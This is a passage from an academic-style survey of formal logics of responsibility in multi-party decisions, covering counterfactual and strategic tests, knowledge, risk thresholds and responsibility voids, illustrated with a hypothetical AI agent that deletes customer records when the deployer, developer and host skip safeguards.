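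Baier and colleagues show this with three prison guards. The prisoner dies if guard 3 shoots, or if guard 1 loads a second gun and guard 2 fires it. Guard 1 loads the gun, guard 2 doesn't fire, and guard 3, who has seen all this, shoots. Guard 3 alone is strategically responsible. If guard 3 would have shot in any case, guard 3 alone is also causally responsible. But if guard 3 is a subordinate who wanted to impress the others by finishing the job, and would not have shot if guard 1 hadn't loaded the gun, then guard 1 is causally responsible too.

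The same reasoning can change the result in the main case of the records example. Suppose D and H act before P, and P would have assigned an overseer if it had seen either a prompt or a backup. D and H are then each causally responsible alone, because P would have assigned an overseer if D had built the prompt or H had provided the backup. P belongs to no minimal coalition, because it could not have prevented the harm without a prompt or a backup for the overseer to use, and D or H could have prevented it without P in the coalition. If instead P would never have assigned anyone, the only minimal coalitions are {P, D} and {P, H}.

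I find this persuasive as an account of influence, but it makes everyone's responsibility depend on what P would have done in a situation that never arose.

Shi notes that such plans are often impossible to observe. Once the Montana board denies a petition, only the governor can know what they would have done with it. A company may leave better evidence, such as a written policy of assigning staff to any tool that prompts for confirmation.

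### From training to monitoring

An AI system goes through training, testing, release, deployment and monitoring, often in the hands of different organisations. Who is responsible for a harm depends heavily on how these stages fit together. If an organisation at any one stage could have stopped the harm alone, for example because the developer, deployer and host could each shut the system down, then each had a preventing strategy. If none of them used it, they are all responsible, regardless of the order in which they acted.

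The results are very different if every stage has to go right. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, describe an assembly line on which each worker in turn can ruin the product beyond repair. Only the last worker can ever guarantee a sound product. If the first worker ruins it, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because a later worker might have ruined it anyway.

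That is a bad result for a model with a flaw from training that no later stage can repair. The trainers would escape responsibility because the testers or the monitoring team might also have failed. One remedy is to ask about a narrower outcome. Shi and Naumov observe that the first worker is still responsible for damaging the product. An investigator can similarly ask who could have prevented the model from leaving training with the flaw. The answer identifies the trainers' failure, though it doesn't settle how much of the eventual harm to attribute to them.

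Many real systems lie between these extremes, as the records example does. In these systems, the test tends to pick out whoever acted last with full power to prevent the harm. Baier and colleagues give an example that helps judge whether this is fair. Three accident victims need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and a victim dies. Only the fourth is strategically responsible. They explain that the fourth knew the last victim's survival depended on her, while the second could hope that others would step in.

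This difference justifies expecting more of the fourth bystander, but not ignoring the second. If the second had helped, the fourth's refusal would not have led to a death. A developer that leaves out a safeguard in the hope that the deployer will compensate is in much the same position as the second bystander.

Parties could also exploit the test. In the last row of the table, D does the same thing in every order, but it is responsible only if it acts after P. An organisation judged by this test alone would have an incentive to commit itself early and leave the others to deal with the consequences. It could even leave them so few options that nobody is responsible.

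However, a developer that can update or withdraw a model after release still has decisions to make, and at each one it may have had the power to prevent the harm.

Another limitation is that the test requires a strategy that guarantees prevention. More thorough testing usually makes a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a developer that skips it may never have had such a strategy to neglect. In *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) propose a logic that combines probability with strategic power, time and knowledge to express a group's responsibility for taking a risk.

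Finally, acting last helps a party only if it can see the earlier choices. If P can't tell whether D built a prompt or H keeps a backup, it can't tell whether assigning an overseer would save the records. Under the strategic test, P is then in the same position as when all three chose at once.

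## What the group knew and what prevention would have cost

A party may be able to prevent a harm but have no way of knowing which action would prevent it. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob pulls either the left one or the right one. He loses if he pulls the short straw. Once Alice has placed the straws, one of his two moves is certain to win. If he makes the other, he is counterfactually responsible for losing, because he had a strategy that would have prevented the loss and didn't use it. Naumov and Tao reject this result because Bob had no way of knowing which straw was which.

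To be blamed for a harm, a party must have known which strategy would prevent it, not just that one existed. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, describe a truck whose brakes fail as it nears a crossing. The driver of an approaching car knows that she can avoid a collision either by slowing down or by speeding up, but which one works depends on the truck's exact speed, which she can't judge. She guesses wrong, and they don't blame her. They do blame a self-driving car that makes the same wrong choice after receiving the truck's speed by radio.

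### Lucky guesses

The usual way to bring knowledge into a game is to require a *uniform* strategy, in which a party takes the same action in all the situations it can't tell apart. Bob can't tell which straw is long, so "pull the right-hand straw" is a uniform strategy for him, but "pull the right-hand straw if it is the long one, and otherwise the left" is not.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition of responsibility also requires the preventing strategy that a coalition had at some point on the actual path to be uniform. This requirement is weaker than their informal description of it, the power to prevent the harm given what the coalition knew, because the strategy has to succeed only from the point the parties had actually reached. If Alice has put the long straw on the right, "pull the right-hand straw" is uniform and succeeds from there. Under this definition, Bob is therefore responsible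 for losing, because he could have made a lucky guess.

Uniformity does make a difference before Alice places the straws. At that point Bob has no uniform strategy that is sure to win, because he would need to pull different straws depending on what she does. Once she has placed them, there is only one actual arrangement, so he does have such a strategy. Under the definition, having one at any point on the path is enough to make him responsible.

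This can be fixed by requiring a single strategy that would succeed in every situation the coalition couldn't distinguish from the actual one. Baier and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of strategic backward responsibility. Naumov and Tao also include it, since they say a coalition is blameworthy only if it *knew how* to prevent the harm. Under this requirement, Bob has no winning strategy, because neither straw is right in both arrangements.

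This repair also weakens the Fairness principle, under which a coalition's blame for a harm was the same in every play where the harm occurred. Under the know-how definition, the blame only has to be the same across such plays when they start from situations the coalition couldn't tell apart. The self-driving car and the human driver can therefore be judged differently for the same collision.

Knowing how is harder to define when a plan has several steps. Naumov and Tao consider a party that knows its next action will leave it temporarily confused about where it is, but also knows that whatever it does while confused, it will then reach a point where it recognises the right move. If it doesn't take that action, it seems responsible for the result. But under a definition that requires a known good action at every step, it would not be responsible. A company that releases software in stages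 can be in this position. It may not know on the first day whether the release is safe, but it may know that it will find out from monitoring in time to reverse the release.

### Whose knowledge counts

We also have to decide whether to pool the information of a coalition's members. Under Naumov and Tao's know-how definition, a coalition can tell two situations apart if any one of its members can. Logicians call this pooled information *distributed knowledge*. Baier and colleagues also pool information, but only what members learned at their own turns in the game. Gladyshev and colleagues instead require every member to know that the joint strategy would work. They consider distributed knowledge too weak a basis for blame and *common knowledge* (everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on) too demanding.

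In a variation on the records example, P must choose between two settings for the agent, A and B, instead of deciding whether to assign an overseer. One setting keeps the agent away from the customer records, and the other lets it delete them. Only D's test results show which is which, and D does not share them. H is not involved. A is the safe setting, but P chooses B, and the agent deletes the records.

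| What the preventing strategy must satisfy | Minimal responsible coalition |
|---|---|
| It works in the actual situation | {P} |
| It is uniform and works in the actual situation | {P} |
| It works in every situation that the members' pooled knowledge leaves open | {P, D} |
| Every member knows that it works | none |

The second row uses Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition, which makes P responsible for failing to guess the safe setting. In the third row, P is not responsible on its own, because neither setting is safe in both of the situations P considers possible. D is not responsible on its own either, because it doesn't choose the setting. Together, P and D had the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm.

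D's silence therefore changes who is responsible. If D had shared its results and P had still chosen B, P alone would be responsible in every row. Because D said nothing, D joins P in the responsible coalition under the third definition, and neither is responsible under the fourth. The result under the fourth is hard to accept, since D could escape responsibility by withholding the information P needed.

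We can avoid it by treating disclosure as a move in the game. D first decides whether to share the results, and P then chooses a setting. Neither could guarantee safety alone, since D might stay silent and P might ignore the results, but together they had a two-step plan that would. Gladyshev and colleagues explain how their logic can express responsibility over a fixed number of steps, which seems to give the right answer here. If P knew that D had tested both settings, then both knew that sharing the results would let P choose safely, and {P, D} is responsible even on the strictest definition. Baier and colleagues need D to have a turn for a different reason, because in their model D's test results enter the pool only if D has a turn after seeing them.

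Ignorance can also make the responsible coalition larger. In another example from Baier and colleagues, ten marksmen form a firing squad. One has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. Only all ten together could have been sure of sparing the prisoner, so only the full squad is strategically responsible. Baier and colleagues' causal test, which disregards what people knew, identifies the marksman with the live bullet as responsible.

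Pooling also makes the test easier to compute. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove that checking whether a coalition is responsible on their definition is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. This means the check is among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had instant answers to NP problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Baier and colleagues have a faster, polynomial-time check because they treat the coalition as one player with a perfect memory and its opponents as another, and standard methods can solve such two-player games quickly. The comparison is slightly unfair because Baier and colleagues measure time against the size of a game tree, which can be far larger than the diagram of states that Yazdanpanah and colleagues use.

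An investigator may also be uncertain about what happened. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume an all-knowing judge and suggest two alternatives for later work. A *cautious* judge would hold a coalition responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a *credulous* judge would need only one such history. Suppose the investigator can't tell from the logs whether D's test results reached P. On the pooled definition, {P} is responsible if the results reached P, and {P, D} is responsible if they didn't. A cautious judge would then hold neither coalition responsible and a credulous judge would hold both responsible, although P belongs to the responsible coalition in either case.

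### Failing to warn

D did wrong by leaving P uninformed, and none of these definitions isolates that fault. Naumov and Tao define a separate kind of blame for it in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (2019). A coalition bears this blame if the harm happened and it knew how *another* coalition could have prevented the harm.

Their example is the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in 1969. Less than two months earlier, Prosenjit Poddar had told a psychiatrist at the University of California that he meant to murder her, and the psychiatrist informed the campus police. In the formal model, Tarasoff's parents can save her by taking her away in the right month, October or November, but only the university knows in which month Poddar is likely to attack. The parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who finds that a patient seriously threatens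 someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may include a warning.

In the settings example, D knew how P could have saved the records, so D is blameworthy in this sense without P. That seems right, but the definition applies whether or not D warned P. If D had sent its results and P had ignored them, D would still have known how P could prevent the loss. To limit the definition to cases where D stayed silent, we could add the condition that P did not know how to prevent the loss. We would also need to ask whether D had any practical way to reach P.

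P may also be to blame for its ignorance. If D had published its results and P never read them, P could have avoided guessing by reading them before it chose. The same is true if P could have tested the settings itself. Under a model that leaves out these options, a party escapes blame for not knowing something it could easily have found out. Naumov and Tao first defined blameworthiness without reference to knowledge, and they noted at the time that what a person should have known matters under American criminal law, as well as what they knew. But if P's own tests would have taken a year and cost more than the records were worth, it seems unreasonable to blame P for skipping them.

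### The price of prevention

Cao and Naumov (2019), in *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games*, measure blame by how much someone would have had to sacrifice to prevent a harm. They start with a case from the Chinese city of Foshan, where a van ran over a two-year-old girl in 2011 and 18 people passed by before a stranger helped. The girl later died. After a similar case in 2017, some people defended the passers-by because a helper might have to pay the victim's medical bills. A court in Nanjing had ordered a man who helped a woman after a fall to pay 40 percent of her costs. The philosopher Shelly Kagan had suggested that the greater the sacrifice needed to prevent a harm, the less someone is to blame for not preventing it.

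To make this exact, Cao and Naumov give every action a cost, and write

> B_C^s φ

to mean that φ happened and that coalition C had a joint action, with a total cost of at most *s*, that would have prevented it. They call *s* the degree of blameworthiness, although a low *s* means more blame. A coalition that is blameworthy at a cost of $100 is also blameworthy at every higher figure, so the useful number is the lowest one.

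Their simplified version of the Foshan case has three passers-by, and helping would cost each of them 1,000 yuan. Either of the first two could have saved the girl, so each is blameworthy at that cost. The third arrived too late to save her and is not blameworthy, whatever helping would cost.

In the original records example, suppose that an overseer costs P $30,000, the prompt costs D $5,000 and the backup costs H $20,000. {P, D} could have prevented the loss for $35,000 and {P, H} for $50,000, so {P, D} is more to blame. Joint power alone doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Considering cost also helps with Bulling and Dastani's example, in which a relative could have prevented a car crash by poisoning one of the drivers. The relative is still a minimal preventing coalition, but one with a very high cost. However, this comparison requires expressing the cost of a murder in the same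 units as the cost of staying at home.

Cao and Naumov count the full cost of the preventing action, which they call the *absolute* sacrifice. The *relative* sacrifice is how much more that action would have cost than what the party actually did. If one of the passers-by had been on the way to spend 1,000 yuan on a wheelchair for an ill child, giving up the wheelchair to help the girl would have involved no relative sacrifice, but it would clearly have been a real one. They therefore prefer the absolute measure here, but accept that the relative measure suits cases where someone cut corners on safety.

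Most AI deployments look more like the second kind of case. Suppose H paid $18,000 to store a backup in the same place as the original, to save money, and the agent deleted both. A separate backup would have cost $20,000. On the absolute measure, H is in the same position as a host that spent nothing. On the relative measure, H could have had a working backup for another $2,000, which counts much more heavily against H.

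Neither measure accounts for the size of the harm. A pair that declined to spend $35,000 gets the same figure whether the records were worth $10,000 or $10 million. A sum of money also doesn't show how heavy the burden is, since $30,000 may be trivial for a large cloud host and ruinous for a small deployer. And because the cost is a total for the coalition, it doesn't show how much each member would have had to pay. If D's prompt cost $34,000 and P's overseer $1,000, {P, D} would still be blameworthy at $35,000.

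### Safeguards that can fail

More thorough testing, an overseer or a backup usually makes a harm less likely but doesn't rule it out. If every safeguard in the records example can fail, even all three parties together cannot guarantee that the records survive. Under every definition so far, a group is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, so nobody is responsible in this case, even if nobody took any precautions.

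Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023), in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold*, respond by treating the risk itself as the bad outcome. They fix an acceptable level of risk, α. A coalition is responsible for exceeding it if

1. the choices that everyone made left the probability of the harm above α,
2. the coalition had a strategy that would have kept the probability at or below α, whatever the others did, and
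3. no smaller coalition within it had one.

Someone can be responsible for exceeding an acceptable level of risk even if no harm occurs. In their example, Alice leaves a party and can take a taxi, with a 1% risk of an accident, or drive home drunk, with a 5% risk. The acceptable level is 2%. She is responsible for exceeding it if she drives, even if she arrives safely, but not if she takes the taxi and it crashes. They compare this with crimes of endangerment, such as leaving a very young child alone at home, where the offence is creating the danger. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, includes an efficient procedure for checking such claims in a given model.

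Suppose the records have a 40% chance of being lost without safeguards. If P assigns an overseer and D builds the prompt, the risk falls to 2%, and it stays at 2% if H also keeps a backup. If only P and H act, it falls to 6%. All other combinations leave it at 40%. When nobody acts, the responsible coalitions depend on the threshold:

| Acceptable risk | {P, D} could have met it | {P, H} could have met it | Responsible coalitions |
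|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no | no | none |
| 5% | yes | no | {P, D} |
| 10% | yes | yes | {P, D} and {P, H} |

At 1%, the strictest standard, the parties have exceeded the acceptable risk by the widest margin, but no coalition is responsible because none could have met the standard, so the gap returns. At 5%, H's backup wouldn't have been good enough, so H is in a responsible coalition only at the most lenient of the three levels. Above 40%, the gap returns because the risk is acceptable.

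Now suppose that P and H act but D does not, which leaves a risk of 6%. At a threshold of 10%, nobody is responsible, even if the records are lost. At 5%, {P, D} is responsible even though P did everything it could, which is a familiar difficulty. If we hold P's and H's choices fixed, as the but-for test does, only D could have brought the risk below 5%.

### Doing without a threshold

In their 2026 paper, Gladyshev and colleagues criticize their earlier approach because laws against endangerment don't usually specify a probability at which conduct becomes irresponsible. They add two definitions that don't require such a threshold.

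Under the first new test, a coalition is responsible if it could have lowered the risk. In one example, an AI adviser chooses a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. Three treatments would reduce this risk to 55%, 30% or 10%. No treatment guarantees survival, so the adviser can't be responsible under the old tests, but under this one it is responsible if it picks the treatment that leaves a 55% or 30% risk. In the main case of the records example, both {P, D} and {P, H} are responsible, since each could have reduced the 40% risk. If P and D both act, nobody is responsible for the remaining 2%.

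This definition can be too demanding, as Gladyshev and colleagues show with a self-driving car on a motorway. Its risk of an accident is 0.001% if it keeps its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it stops in a car park. A car that had to minimise risk would have to stay parked. Their second definition therefore applies only if the party *increased* the risk from its starting level, so the car is responsible for speeding up but not for keeping its speed. In the medical example, however, this lets the adviser choose the worst treatment without being responsible, because its 55% risk is still below the initial 60%.

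In the records case, who is responsible under this definition depends on when we start measuring the risk. If we start when the agent is already running without safeguards, the risk is 40%, and the three parties don't increase it by doing nothing. If we start before P switched the agent on, when the risk was close to zero, then P alone would be responsible, because P raised the risk and could have avoided doing so by leaving the agent off. So this definition replaces the choice of a threshold with the choice of a starting point, which can matter just as much.

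### Who sets the threshold

A threshold still has advantages. It allows for some risk being worth accepting, and a party can know in advance what it has to achieve. But the user of the logic has to supply the number. In the records example, an investigator decides whether H appears in the findings by choosing between 5% and 10%. If the investigator chooses after the loss, H can fairly complain that the standard was picked to include it.

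The parties themselves are poorly placed to set the risk threshold. All three would escape blame under an impossibly strict threshold of 1% as well as under a very lax one of 50%, so either would suit them. A contract or a regulator could set the threshold before deployment, and whoever does so should check that some coalition can meet it. They should also settle who estimates the risks. If D's engineers put the risk with a backup at 6% and H's put it at 4%, then under a 5% threshold H counts as able to prevent the harm only on its own engineers' estimate.

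Estimates may not need to be very precise. The logic in the 2026 paper allows only a finite set of probability values, and Gladyshev and colleagues point out that people often assess risks in a few broad categories. For example, a medicine's leaflet may list side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Broad categories reduce disputes over small differences, although people can still disagree about a risk near the edge of a category.

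A graded measure avoids a sharp line. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) analyses responsibility for raising the probability of a harm, giving a value to each decision that led to the outcome and combining the values into a figure for the group. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) measures a group's blame relative to a probability distribution over causal accounts of how the outcome might arise. Unlike the know-how tests, this takes uncertain knowledge into account.

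In the example with two agent settings, suppose P has seen evidence that makes setting A 90% likely to be the safe one, but chooses B anyway. P is excused under the know-how tests because it didn't *know* that A was safe, just as it would be if it had no evidence. If we treat its uncertainty as a risk, P accepted a 90% chance of losing the records when it could have had a 10% chance. At a threshold of 10%, P alone is responsible. At 5%, P could have met the standard only with D's test results, so the responsible coalition is {P, D}.

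## Outcomes for which no single party is responsible

When P, D and H all do nothing in the records example, none of them is counterfactually responsible for the loss, since none could have ruled it out alone. According to *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009), the philosopher Philip Pettit worries that members of a group could exploit such voids by organising its decisions to suit themselves, knowing that nobody will be to blame if harm results. How easily they could do so depends on how the group makes its decisions and on which test of responsibility we use.

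### A decision that every member opposed

Pettit's main example is the *discursive dilemma*, in which a committee votes on the reasons for a decision instead of on the decision itself. In the version in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte 2021), three people are deciding whether to interview a candidate for an academic job. They vote separately on whether the candidate is a good researcher, is a good teacher, and will carry out administrative duties. The committee interviews the candidate if a majority votes yes on each question.

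| Question | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good researcher? | no | yes | yes | yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Good teacher? | yes | no | yes | yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Will do the administration? | yes | yes | no | yes, by 2 to 1 |
| Worth inviting? (no vote taken) | no | no | no | **invited** |

Suppose a three-member committee votes separately on each objection to inviting a candidate. All three members think the committee should reject the candidate, but each has a different reason, so each objection gets only one vote and the committee sends the invitation. Pettit holds that if the invitation turns out to be a mistake, no member is responsible for it. A panel reviewing an AI agent before release could likewise approve an agent that every member thinks it should reject, if it voted separately on the agent's access limits, logging and backups.

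Under the counterfactual test, no single member is responsible here either, because any one member could have voted no on everything and still lost to the other two. Under the but-for test, all three are responsible. A, for example, could have stopped the invitation by voting no on teaching, because B had also voted no on it.

Braham and van Hees use a different test. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if

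1. their conduct was an autonomous choice,
2. it was a causal factor in the outcome, and
3. they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

A sleepwalker who makes a mess fails the first condition, and a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking death fails the last. Braham and van Hees use the NESS test for the causal condition. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) makes the last condition more exact by requiring that the person had another option that was less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if it was not certain to prevent it.

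Braham and van Hees had applied this idea to the discursive dilemma in 2011. They argued, as Duijf and Van De Putte report, that each member's best way to avoid the invitation was to vote no on every question. Nobody did, so all three are responsible. This assumes that members may vote against their real opinions, which Braham and van Hees think is acceptable because voting is often strategic. They call Pettit's void a *normative* void because it arises only if a moral rule forbids insincere voting.

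Their assumption is plausible for a hiring committee, but less so for a panel of safety reviewers. A reviewer who reports that the logging is faulty while believing it is fine corrupts the information the panel exists to collect. Letting the reviewers also vote on the release would be better.

This test also removes the void in the main case of the records example. D's failure to build a prompt was a cause of the loss under NESS, and if D had built one, it would have had no chance of contributing to the loss. D is therefore responsible if it thought H might keep no backup. The same reasoning applies to H, and P is responsible whatever it expected of the others. Whether the main case is a void therefore depends on whether responsibility requires that a party could have guaranteed safety or only that it could have done more to avoid contributing to the harm.

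Some voids remain after the change of test. Suppose P assigns an overseer, D has good reason to be certain that H keeps a backup, and H has good reason to be certain that D has built a prompt. Both are wrong, and the records are lost. Neither D nor H thought its omission could contribute to a loss, and P did its part. Braham and van Hees call this an *epistemic* void. They consider such voids rare in committees, but concede that their argument is much less convincing elsewhere. Companies that rely on one another's assurances about safeguards could easily create an epistemic void.

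### When no vote would have been better

Duijf and Van De Putte work out exactly when this kind of committee can produce a void, even if members may vote insincerely. They compare votes without using probabilities. One vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids the decision in every case where the other would, and in at least one more. A member is responsible for a decision if a better vote was available. There is a void if the committee makes the decision even though no member had a better vote available.

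Their main theorem is that a procedure has no voids for a given decision if and only if no unbeatable vote against the decision would produce it if every member cast that vote. If there were such a vote, all the members could cast it and get the decision they had done their best to avoid. The theorem covers procedures with at least three members in which a lone dissenter can't settle any question against all the others, so it doesn't apply to vetoes.

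In the discursive dilemma, a "yes" on any question can only help the candidate. A committee member who opposes the invitation can do no better than vote "no" on all three questions, and a committee that adopts three noes doesn't invite the candidate. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that responsibility voids never occur when a given answer to a question always pushes the decision in the same direction.

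Their example of a procedure that does have voids is a panel of three experts advising on a farm policy. The panel answers three questions by majority vote: whether the policy would create serious inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. It recommends the policy if there would be no serious inequality and the other two answers match. Suppose all three experts say the policy would create no serious inequality and would produce a surplus, but society doesn't need one. The panel rejects the policy, and this turns out to be a mistake.

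No expert could have cast a better vote for avoiding the rejection, because answering "no surplus" would have helped if the others saw no need for a surplus but hurt if they did. Nobody is therefore responsible for the rejection, even though the experts were allowed to vote insincerely. The same panel has no responsibility void for *adopting* a bad policy, because an expert can always work against adoption by answering that the policy would create inequality.

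Software settings can interact in the same way. For example, two programs might work together only if both use the old data format or both use the new one. In the records example, by contrast, a precaution never does damage, so each party always knows which option is safer.

### Responsibility for different parts of an outcome

Braham and van Hees also ask what a procedure must give up to avoid voids. They treat an outcome as a set of features, and someone can be responsible for one feature but not another. In their example, a hiring committee chooses between Ben and Alice, who both work on the theory of voting, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. The chair is responsible for two features of the outcome, that the department hired a voting theorist and that it hired a man. The member who voted for Alice is responsible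 for only the first, and the member who voted for Charlie for only the second.

They call this *fragmentation*, as distinct from diffusion, in which several parties are responsible for the same thing. They then prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes never produces voids or fragmentation, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that one person can force any outcome. A procedure that shares power can therefore avoid voids only by allowing some fragmentation.

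The theorem shows that some combination of choices leads to a void or to fragmentation, but not that this combination is likely. It also treats every possible grouping of outcomes as a feature that someone should answer for, even trivial ones such as whether the successful candidate is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof doesn't need all the groupings, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to trivial features.

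They would rather accept fragmentation than a void, which they think would let culpable managers escape blame after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. But fragmentation makes blame harder to compare. Suppose an AI agent deletes records, which takes a service offline, and the loss is permanent because the host has no backup. If the developer is responsible for the interruption and the host for the permanence, someone still has to decide which matters more, and each company will argue that the other's part does. This drawback seems tolerable, since courts and investigators have to make such comparisons anyway.

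### Someone who could have decided either way

In their 2025 paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao return to the counterfactual test and to decisions with two possible outcomes, "yes" and "no". A decision can take several steps, and everyone sees what happened at earlier steps. They call a party a *dictator* at some point if, from there, it has one strategy that guarantees "yes" and another that guarantees "no". They prove that a procedure has no voids, for either outcome, if and only if every path through it contains a point at which some party is a dictator. They call such a procedure an *elected dictatorship* because the course of events can determine who holds this power.

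A dictator on every path is enough because, whatever the outcome, the dictator could have secured the opposite one and is therefore responsible.

To prove the converse, suppose a procedure has no voids, and consider the first point on any path where some party, X, can guarantee an outcome, say "yes". If X can't also guarantee "no" at that point, X can follow its strategy for "yes" while the others respond in ways that never let X guarantee "no". Nobody else can guarantee "no" during this time, because X can guarantee "yes". The outcome is then "yes", and nobody ever had a strategy to prevent it. That would be a void, which contradicts the assumption, so X must be able to guarantee either outcome at that point, making X a dictator there.

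A dean who can decide a matter personally or hand it to a committee of three is a dictator at the first step, so delegating the decision doesn't rid the dean of responsibility for it. Naumov and Tao contrast this with a miniature US Senate of two senators, in which the Vice President votes only to break a tie. The Vice President is a dictator when the senators disagree, but when they agree, nobody is responsible for the result, because neither senator could have settled it alone.

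The theorem can make voids look harder to avoid than they are, because it counts voids for both outcomes. In Naumov and Tao's example, the launch rule for American Minuteman II missiles, the President must authorise a launch and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both. All three people are responsible if the missiles are launched, because any of them could have prevented it. But nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch.

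This procedure has no dictator at any point, yet it leaves no void if the harm in question is a launch. Voids arise only for the failure to launch, which would count as a harm if the country needed to retaliate. To avoid voids for a particular harm, it is enough that on every path to that harm, some party could at some point have guaranteed that it would not happen. No party needs the power to guarantee the harm itself. Giving several parties an effective off switch for an AI system meets this condition.

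We can also turn the records example into an elected dictatorship by adding an earlier step at which P decides whether to use the agent. P can then leave the agent off, which guarantees that it doesn't delete the records, or switch it on without an overseer, which guarantees the loss. This puts P in the dean's position, so P is responsible for every loss, even if it assigned an overseer and D and H did nothing. Braham and van Hees's requirement of a *reasonable* alternative helps in assessing this result. It seems fair if P could run its business without the agent, but harsh if P needed an agent and every one on the market had the same weaknesses.

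A procedure without voids can also lead to blaming the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe a real accident in which a driver braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit the car from behind. In their model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision, but the car's driver could have by carrying on. There is no void or diffusion in this case, but the only responsible party is the car's driver, who was trying to obey the law.

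The exact match between dictators and the absence of voids holds only when the parties have full information and there are only two outcomes. When parties can't see everything that has happened, Naumov and Tao require a responsible party to have known how to prevent the outcome. There are still no voids if every path contains someone who knows how to secure either outcome, but some procedures without voids lack such a person. Every procedure without voids must have, on each path, someone who knows how to secure one outcome and has a strategy for the other, perhaps without knowing which strategy it is. With a third possible outcome, such as "maybe", a procedure can have no voids even if no party can guarantee any outcome, because it is enough that one party can block each outcome.

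### Putting several decisions in one party's hands

An obvious remedy is to merge some of the parties. If one firm is both P and D in the records example, it can save the records whatever H does, so it is responsible for every loss. Merging P and H also works, but merging D and H does not, because the merged firm still depends on P.

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, show that the order of action matters too. In their example, each of three factories must dump its waste in one of two lakes: factory 1 in Lake A or B, factory 2 in B or C, and factory 3 in C or A. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish, and the harm to avoid is fish dying in any lake. The factories act in numerical order, and each sees the earlier choices. If factory 1 chooses A and factory 2 chooses C, factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does. No factory is counterfactually responsible,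 because none ever had a strategy that guaranteed that no fish would die.

Putting factories 2 and 3 under one company removes the void, because that company sees which lake factory 1 has used and can send its own two loads to the other two lakes. The void remains if the company runs factories 1 and 2 instead, since factory 3 could spoil any plan the company made.

Merging P and D into one firm has drawbacks. If everyone chooses at the same time, H is then never counterfactually responsible, even in cases where a backup would have saved the records. The void may also reappear inside the firm, where one team assigns overseers and another builds prompts. The firm as a whole would answer for the loss, but it might still be unable to find anyone who could have prevented it.

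### Responsibility for the void

Another approach is to leave the parties as they are and ask who could have prevented the *void*, the absence of anyone responsible for the outcome. If nobody reviews a paper submitted to a conference, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned a reviewer, nobody is responsible in the ordinary sense for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) extends this example and the general idea, building on work by Shi.

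A party has *second-order* responsibility for a harm if nobody is counterfactually responsible for it, but the party had a strategy guaranteeing that somebody would be if the harm happened. If nobody has second-order responsibility either, we can ask who could have prevented that second gap in responsibility, and so on for higher orders. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* parties each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower, as long as the harm was avoidable at the start.

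In the main case of the records example, second order is enough, but who is responsible varies with the order of action:

| Order of action | Second-order responsible when nobody takes a precaution |
|---|---|
| D, H, P | D and H |
| P, D, H | P |
| D, P, H | D and P |

If D and H go first, either of them could have given P the means to save the records, and P would then have been responsible for any loss. If P goes first, it could have assigned an overseer, and D and H could then each have saved the records on their turn.

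Jiang and Naumov present higher-order responsibility as an alternative to blaming groups. They suggest that group blame can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each member blames the others, whereas their method promotes individual accountability. The table only partly supports this, because in two of the three orders the responsibility still falls on two parties. The two methods can also give different results about who is at fault. In every order, the minimal preventing coalitions are {P, D} and {P, H}. P belongs to both, but has no second-order responsibility when it acts last.

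The orders also don't measure how bad the conduct was. In Jiang and Naumov's version of the polluted river, each of three factories holds enough waste to kill the fish alone. If the first factory to act dumps its waste, the fish are certain to die. But that factory has only third-order responsibility, because if it had held back, the fish would have survived only if the other two had held back as well. If the last factory is the only one to dump, it has ordinary responsibility, even though it did the same thing as the first factory, with the same result.

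### Several parties answering for every harm

In August 2026 Mohsen and Naumov proposed a stronger aim than avoiding voids. A procedure has *k-oversight* if at least *k* parties are counterfactually responsible whenever the harm happens. One-oversight rules out voids. With two-oversight, a single careless or malicious party can't bring about the harm unless another party also fails to use its power to stop it. The proposal is meant for systems of several AI agents, and they compare it to the separation of duties in information security, where different people must carry out different steps of a sensitive process.

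They illustrate it with a larger version of the lakes example. Six factories now act in order, and each lake has four of them on its shore. Factories 4, 5 and 6 have the same choices of lake as factories 1, 2 and 3, and four loads of waste kill the fish in a lake. If one AI agent decides for all six factories, it can always spread the waste evenly, so it is responsible for any deaths, but there is nobody to catch its mistakes.

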